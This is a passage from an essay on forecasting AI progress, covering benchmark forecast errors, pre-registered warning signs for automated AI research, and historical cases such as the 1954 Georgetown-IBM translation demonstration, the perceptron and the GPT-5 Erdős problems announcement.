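Because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, an error of 62 percentage points exaggerates how far off a forecast was. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier in early 2026, and Fable 5 scored 88 percent. The two models are 12.5 points apart on Epoch AI's index, a gap that the trend would cover in less than 11 months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a September score of 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the same tier.

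Measuring Todd's error in time is fairer. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored about 75 percent on the hardest tier, so models had passed 32 percent at least eight months before Todd expected. That is a substantial error for a forecast covering less than two years, but much smaller than the gap between 32 and 94 suggests.

Repeated misses in the same direction across forecasters are more worrying than any single miss. Someone who uses evidence well should be too optimistic on some questions and too pessimistic on others. Otherwise the balance in the formula fails, and the forecaster could improve by moving every date in the same direction. Survey forecasts mostly moved earlier from 2016 to 2019 and again from 2022 to 2023, yet in Todd's scoring nearly everyone except the company leaders was still too pessimistic. This suggests that forecasters revised their forecasts too little each time.

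There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that forecasts are too pessimistic. Forecasts from the same 18 months tend to succeed or fail together, as Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 did. The conclusion is also about scores and revenue, which rose quickly, and a similar review of predictions made in the 2010s about driverless cars would have found them too optimistic. Anyone who now adds a fixed correction for pessimism is assuming that the next 18 months will resemble the last.

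### Milestones named in advance

Much of the trouble with milestones comes from choosing them after the fact. One remedy is to agree beforehand which developments would matter, and *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to do this.

In their method, experts first list the abilities they think AI would need before some major change, such as human-level intelligence. They then draw the abilities as points on a diagram, with an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first would help bring about the second. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because reaching it would make a lot of further progress possible at once. One of their examples was flexible memory, the ability to store what one has learned in a form useful for new problems.

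The diagram directly addresses the first-step fallacy, because the experts have to draw the path before the success happens, and others can dispute the arrows. But it is still only their opinion. In the 1970s many experts would have drawn an arrow from championship chess to planning and learning, so Deep Blue would have set off a false alarm.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, collected a less formal set of warning signs. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers, many from leading AI companies, about whether AI would come to automate AI research, and asked what evidence would change their minds. The most common answer, given in eight interviews, was coding ability. Five researchers wanted what one called "existence proofs", single demonstrations that AI can do a piece of research alone,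 even if unreliably. A little over a year after the interviews, some of the more specific signs can be checked against what has happened.

| Sign named in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Top results in mathematics and programming contests | Already reached when the researcher named it |
| A 50 percent time horizon of 40 hours | Unclear, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable |
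| AI making AI researchers ten times as productive | No sign of it, though AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic |
| A new training method, invented by AI, that works on a large model | Unmet in Epoch AI's test, where the best agent without access to the human method achieved 15 percent of its gain |
| Clear improvement at judging research ideas in unfamiliar areas | Little evidence, with the best model at 60 percent agreement in *TASTE* |

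The researcher who chose the 40-hour horizon thought it might be five doublings away. At one doubling every four months, a model would reach it in spring 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. METR's tasks may be too short to show when a model gets there, which illustrates how a milestone can become harder to measure as it becomes more important.

AI mathematics has advanced enormously, but the signs closest to actual research have not appeared. A forecaster who had written down this list in 2025 would therefore have a reason not to conclude from the solution of the Riemann hypothesis that AI is about to do AI research on its own. Without a list made in advance, the forecaster might be tempted to decide in November 2026 that solving a famous problem had been the crucial sign all along.

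Several of the researchers objected to turning such signs into red lines, thresholds that would oblige companies or governments to act. One of them, who works on forecasting, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people care about. A benchmark score is easy to check, but an AI can easily reach it without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the real concern, but honest observers could disagree for months about whether it had happened. Another researcher, at a leading company, thought AI might cross a threshold fixed today without much consequence, which would make the rule look silly in hindsight.

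Five of the researchers clearly preferred regular reporting by the companies to fixed limits. Such reports would also help forecasters. Half of the 20 researchers with a clear view expected companies to keep to themselves any models that can do AI research. If they do, the most important milestone might happen without a demonstration that trend-spotters could see.

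## Why observers read too much or too little into milestones

Observers without a trend line or a written forecast have to judge a milestone by the event itself and by what people say about it. Some infer more about future ability than the milestone supports, and others infer less. The same demonstration can cause both errors, because people who feel misled by it often dismiss the whole approach behind it.

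### Russian translation in 1954

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. IBM and Georgetown University had built the program, which had 250 word stems and endings and six rules, according to Hutchins (2004) in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*.

The rules were simple. The stem "ugl-", for example, can mean "angle" or "coal", so the program checked the ending and chose "angle" for "-a" and "coal" for "-ya". Other rules swapped two words or added a preposition. The program considered at most two translations of a word and looked only at adjacent words. None of the sentences was a question or contained a "not".

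Most of the 60 or so sentences were about chemistry, such as how to make starch from potatoes. Reporters preferred the ones on other subjects, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Those were weaker evidence because the team had written special dictionary entries and codes for them. With a bigger dictionary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same pattern.

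Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he also forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating important subjects in several languages. One newspaper reported an estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That was 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules, and the demonstration gave no reason to think the number of rules would grow so slowly.

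Georgetown received a large grant in 1956. Its researchers studied the 1954 code for a few months and then abandoned it. Ten years later a government committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), reviewed the field. ALPAC (1966) put government spending on machine translation and related work at about $20 million over ten years and found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". After human correction, the Air Force's machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 from outside translators. In one sample, a later version of the Georgetown system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets" and left the word for rats in Russian.

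The committee also printed some of the 1954 sentences and pointed out that they were more readable than the later systems' output. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a serious flaw, because the 1954 program had been built for its test sentences while the later systems had to translate ordinary scientific text. The demonstration that had made translation look easy in 1954 now made the later systems look worse than they were.

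### The perceptron in 1958

Rosenblatt's perceptron, the ancestor of today's neural networks, was announced with even more ambitious claims. In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* described the concept as "successfully demonstrated and proven" and promised a machine that could recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control". The machine was still about a year from completion, and Rosenblatt had only simulated it on an ordinary IBM computer.

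In the demonstration for reporters, the computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about 50 tries. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Rosenblatt himself making a similar claim about conscious machine brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line.

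Rosenblatt's technical claims were much easier to check. In an article for his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a small perceptron trained on 100 squares and 100 circles would correctly classify 92 percent of the figures from its training and 85 percent of new ones. But during training, an experimenter had to force it to give the right answers. Without this, the version Rosenblatt had developed by then ended up giving the same response to everything.

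Rosenblatt later proved that a perceptron will learn any classification that some setting of its connections can produce. Unfortunately, some very simple tasks have no such setting. In its most basic form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total is above a threshold $\theta$. Suppose it should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, that requires

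$$w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad 0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

The first two conditions imply that $w_1 + w_2$ is greater than $2\theta$. Since $\theta$ isn't negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2$ is also greater than $\theta$, which contradicts the last condition. A network with more layers can do the task, but researchers in the 1960s had no good way to train one.

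The finished perceptron filled a room and had 400 light sensors. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes a film from the mid-1960s in which a perceptron classifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman, apparently because of his hair. The result was respectable for the hardware of the time, but the public had been expecting an electronic brain.

Wenz (2017) writes in *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that by the 1970s the field was ready to give up on neural networks entirely. Their mathematical limits may not have been the only reason. Olazaran, who studied the controversy, argues that the official verdict against neural networks owed a lot to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that had the funding and the authority. Researchers took up neural networks again in the late 1980s, and nearly all leading AI systems now use them. It is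 hard to say how much time the field lost, because large networks weren't feasible until more computing power and data became available anyway.

### Ten Erdős problems in 2025

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős posed and shows whether anyone has solved them. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

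On Bloom's website, "open" only means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", Hassabis called it embarrassing, OpenAI's post disappeared, and staff who had spread the claim apologized (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). The damage was mostly to OpenAI's reputation, because Bloom could check the claim right away.

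Some of the reaction read too little into the result. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, treated the blunder as a sign that the company's path to superintelligence was getting "fuzzier", and dismissed what GPT-5 had done as scraping answers off the internet. But GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom, who keeps the list, didn't know about, and he thought its ability to search the literature was useful and impressive.

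Seven months later, an OpenAI model did disprove a famous Erdős conjecture, but the false report had anticipated this only by luck. Once the report was shown to be false, a forecaster should have returned to roughly their forecast from before Weil's post, perhaps raising it slightly to account for the literature search and trusting OpenAI's next announcement a little less. Lowering the forecast below its earlier level was a mistake, because the episode didn't test whether AI could solve an open problem.

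### Why demonstrations mislead people

Organizers of demonstrations naturally pick tasks their system can do. Before IBM programmed the rules for the 1954 demonstration, the Georgetown team had people who knew no Russian work through them by hand on cards, so the team had a good idea of what the computer would print. Hutchins adds that researchers in later years often gave a translation system extra grammar and vocabulary for the text they planned to show.

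The organizers also tend to benefit from attention. Dostert wanted to attract money for research at Georgetown, and he succeeded. Hutchins found in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that many newspapers copied IBM's press release word for word, including the forecast of three to five years. A reader who saw the forecast in several newspapers might have taken it for the opinion of several journalists, though it came from one interested party.

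A sponsor can also control what outsiders learn afterward. Aaronson complained in 2011 that IBM had refused to let Kasparov study Deep Blue's earlier games, and had dismantled the machine right after the match, before it had played enough to earn a rating. The win was real, but this left people with only six games by which to judge the 1997 machine.

People then fill gaps in what they know about the machine by judging it as they would a person, the mistake Brooks described. Reporters in 1954 were impressed that the operator knew no Russian, as if that meant the machine did. Anyone who also commits the first-step fallacy will expect this imagined ability to keep growing.

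The audience rarely sees anything that would correct the impression. Nobody at IBM's headquarters saw the program attempt a sentence with a word outside its dictionary. Most visitors could not have written a Russian sentence to test it, and they had no way to know how little of the language the demonstration covered. The perceptron's failures were published, but in a laboratory magazine that few newspaper readers would have opened.

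### Redefining intelligence after a success

Observers who read too little into a milestone often decide that, because a machine can now do the task, it never needed intelligence. McCorduck complained about this habit, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the observation that AI is whatever nobody has done yet.

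Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and that people would then have to think more of computers, less of human thinking, or less of chess. Judging by history, he expected them to think less of chess. After Deep Blue won, many commentators did call the game mere calculation.

The reaction to Watson was similar. The Week's *Watson*, a round-up of opinion from just before the broadcast, includes one writer who compared the machine to the talking GPS in his car and another who credited its programmers. Kurzweil predicted that people would next choose creativity or self-awareness as the essential human quality. He was right that people keep changing their choice, but he read too much into Watson himself by treating it as having mastered language.

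In 1979 Hofstadter guessed in print that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping wings. A year later the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite, that denying Deep Blue could think was like denying that an airplane could fly.

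Was Hofstadter moving the goalposts? A win at chess can show that the machine has an ability, such as humanlike planning, or that chess doesn't need that ability. Suppose an observer gives the first a 10 percent chance and the second a 20 percent chance, independently, and the machine wins if either is true. The chance of a win is then

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28$$

After a win, the chance that the machine has the ability rises to $0.10/0.28$, or about 36 percent. The chance that chess doesn't need it rises to $0.20/0.28$, or about 71 percent. (The two add up to more than 100 percent because both can be true.) So the win alone should raise the observer's estimate of the machine and lower their estimate of what chess requires. Deep Blue's design included nothing like human planning, so the machine lacked the ability and chess doesn't need it. Hofstadter drew the correct conclusion from the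 evidence, which meant that his own forecast had been wrong.

This defense is weaker for someone who never looks at how the machine works, and it gets weaker still after many successes. If a person says ten times that a task requires understanding, and each time decides afterward that it didn't, then either most things don't require understanding or the machines have acquired it. Either possibility should change the person's forecast of what machines will do next.

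Hofstadter seems to have explained away individual AI successes for decades before the whole series changed his view. In 2018 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* on how shallow Google Translate was. In one example, he had it translate into French a passage about a couple with "his" and "her" versions of everything. French possessives agree with the thing owned, so the program gave the couple the same car twice. In a 2023 interview, he said that the run of successes in chess, Go, translation and conversation had shaken some of his deepest beliefs, and that he was frightened by how fast AI was advancing. This is one person's change of mind, so it is weak evidence about AI.

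### What the two errors cost

Suppose preparing for a development costs $C$, and being caught unprepared costs $L$. If preparation prevents the whole loss and the development has probability $p$, preparing is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

When preparation is cheap, even a doubtful milestone may justify it, but an expensive and irreversible step needs much better evidence.

Funders of machine translation have made both errors. Hutchins thinks American research spending before 1966 was nearer $12 million or $13 million than the committee's total of $20 million, which included computer equipment and unrelated work. That was still a lot of money for a poor return. The reaction also did harm, because substantial American funding stopped for about 20 years, although some projects had already ended and a few carried on. Nelson (1967) wrote that only a few American institutions still had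 projects in the field.

The cut went further than the committee had recommended. A letter accompanying ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on research into computers and language. The committee had looked only at the American government's need for Russian translations, so it missed other uses. By the late 1970s Canada was using a program called METEO to translate weather forecasts into French. Forecasts have a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences, which suited the methods of the time.

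In June 2011, Nevada passed a law telling its motor vehicle department to write rules for driverless cars, nine years before the public could take a driverless taxi anywhere in the United States. If Nevada was reading too much into the technology's progress, it wasted little more than some officials' time. The European Union had more trouble with language models. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, when GPT-3 was almost a year old, but the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them during the negotiations, and disagreement about them nearly kept the law from passing in late 2023.

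Members of the public can also lose out by expecting too much or too little of AI. In 2023 a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. The next year an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals. The employee had been suspicious of an email asking for the money, but was reassured by a video call with colleagues who were all AI-generated fakes. Someone who knew that AI could fake such a call would not have treated it as proof.

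Reading too much into milestones could do the most damage when it shapes career advice. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Hospitals kept training them. Even in the Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, a radiologist read every image. Training a radiologist takes about ten years, so a hospital system that had followed the advice could not have reversed the decision quickly.

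### Four habits that help

The simplest precaution is to write down what a result would show before it arrives. For the Erdős problems, a forecaster could have written that a new proof checked by outside mathematicians would be evidence of research ability, while finding a solution that was already published would be evidence of good literature search. The forecaster would then have known to ask which kind of result Weil was announcing.

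There is good evidence that people can't rely on their memory of what they predicted. In a study published in 1975, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterward, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

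Medicine offers some evidence that written commitments change conclusions. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart disease trials funded by one American institute. Of 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. The treatments and other things also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

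The discussion under Aaronson's 2011 post included a good version of this exercise for sceptics. The task was to name the next step after *Jeopardy!* that IBM could use for a publicity stunt in 2025, without answering "pass the Turing test". A sceptic who names an intermediate step has less room to redefine it later.

Asking for the failure rate also helps. At the 1954 demonstration, a chemist who read Russian could have picked sentences at random from a journal. Even if the program could translate half of all such sentences, which is far too generous, the chance of at least one failure in five tries would have been

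$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$$

The best evidence for this habit comes from drug advertising. In a randomized trial published in 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch showed people advertisements for two heartburn drugs. One group saw the ordinary advertisements, and the other saw versions that replaced the small print with a table of how often each drug worked and caused side effects. When asked which drug they would take, 68 percent of those who saw the table chose the better one, compared with 31 percent of the others. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with AI announcements, but they resemble advertisements closely enough that a similar table could plausibly help their readers too.

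A third habit is to change the task slightly and see whether the system still succeeds. In 1954, adding a "not" or a question mark would have been enough to expose the system's limits. In 2024 researchers at Apple added remarks to school math problems that made no difference to the answer. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. Accuracy on such problems fell by up to 65 percent, though much less for the strongest model tested. Newer models are far better at mathematics, so the result is now mainly a reason to use the method. Changing the conditions can also show that observers have read too little into a result. GPT-5.6 Sol played the ARC-AGI-3 games much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

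Finally, any judgment about a milestone should have a date for review. In a large study of forecasting tournaments, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that people who revised their forecasts often and in small steps were more accurate than those who made rare, large changes. This is only a correlation, and it may be that careful people revise more often.

The committee's 1966 verdict set no date for review. Hutchins writes that for years afterward, an interest in machine translation was something to keep quiet about. A Japanese group published a detailed reconsideration of the verdict in 1989, 23 years later. A sceptic who concluded in October 2025 that AI could not solve open Erdős problems, and planned to check again after a year, would have found the conclusion already out of date.
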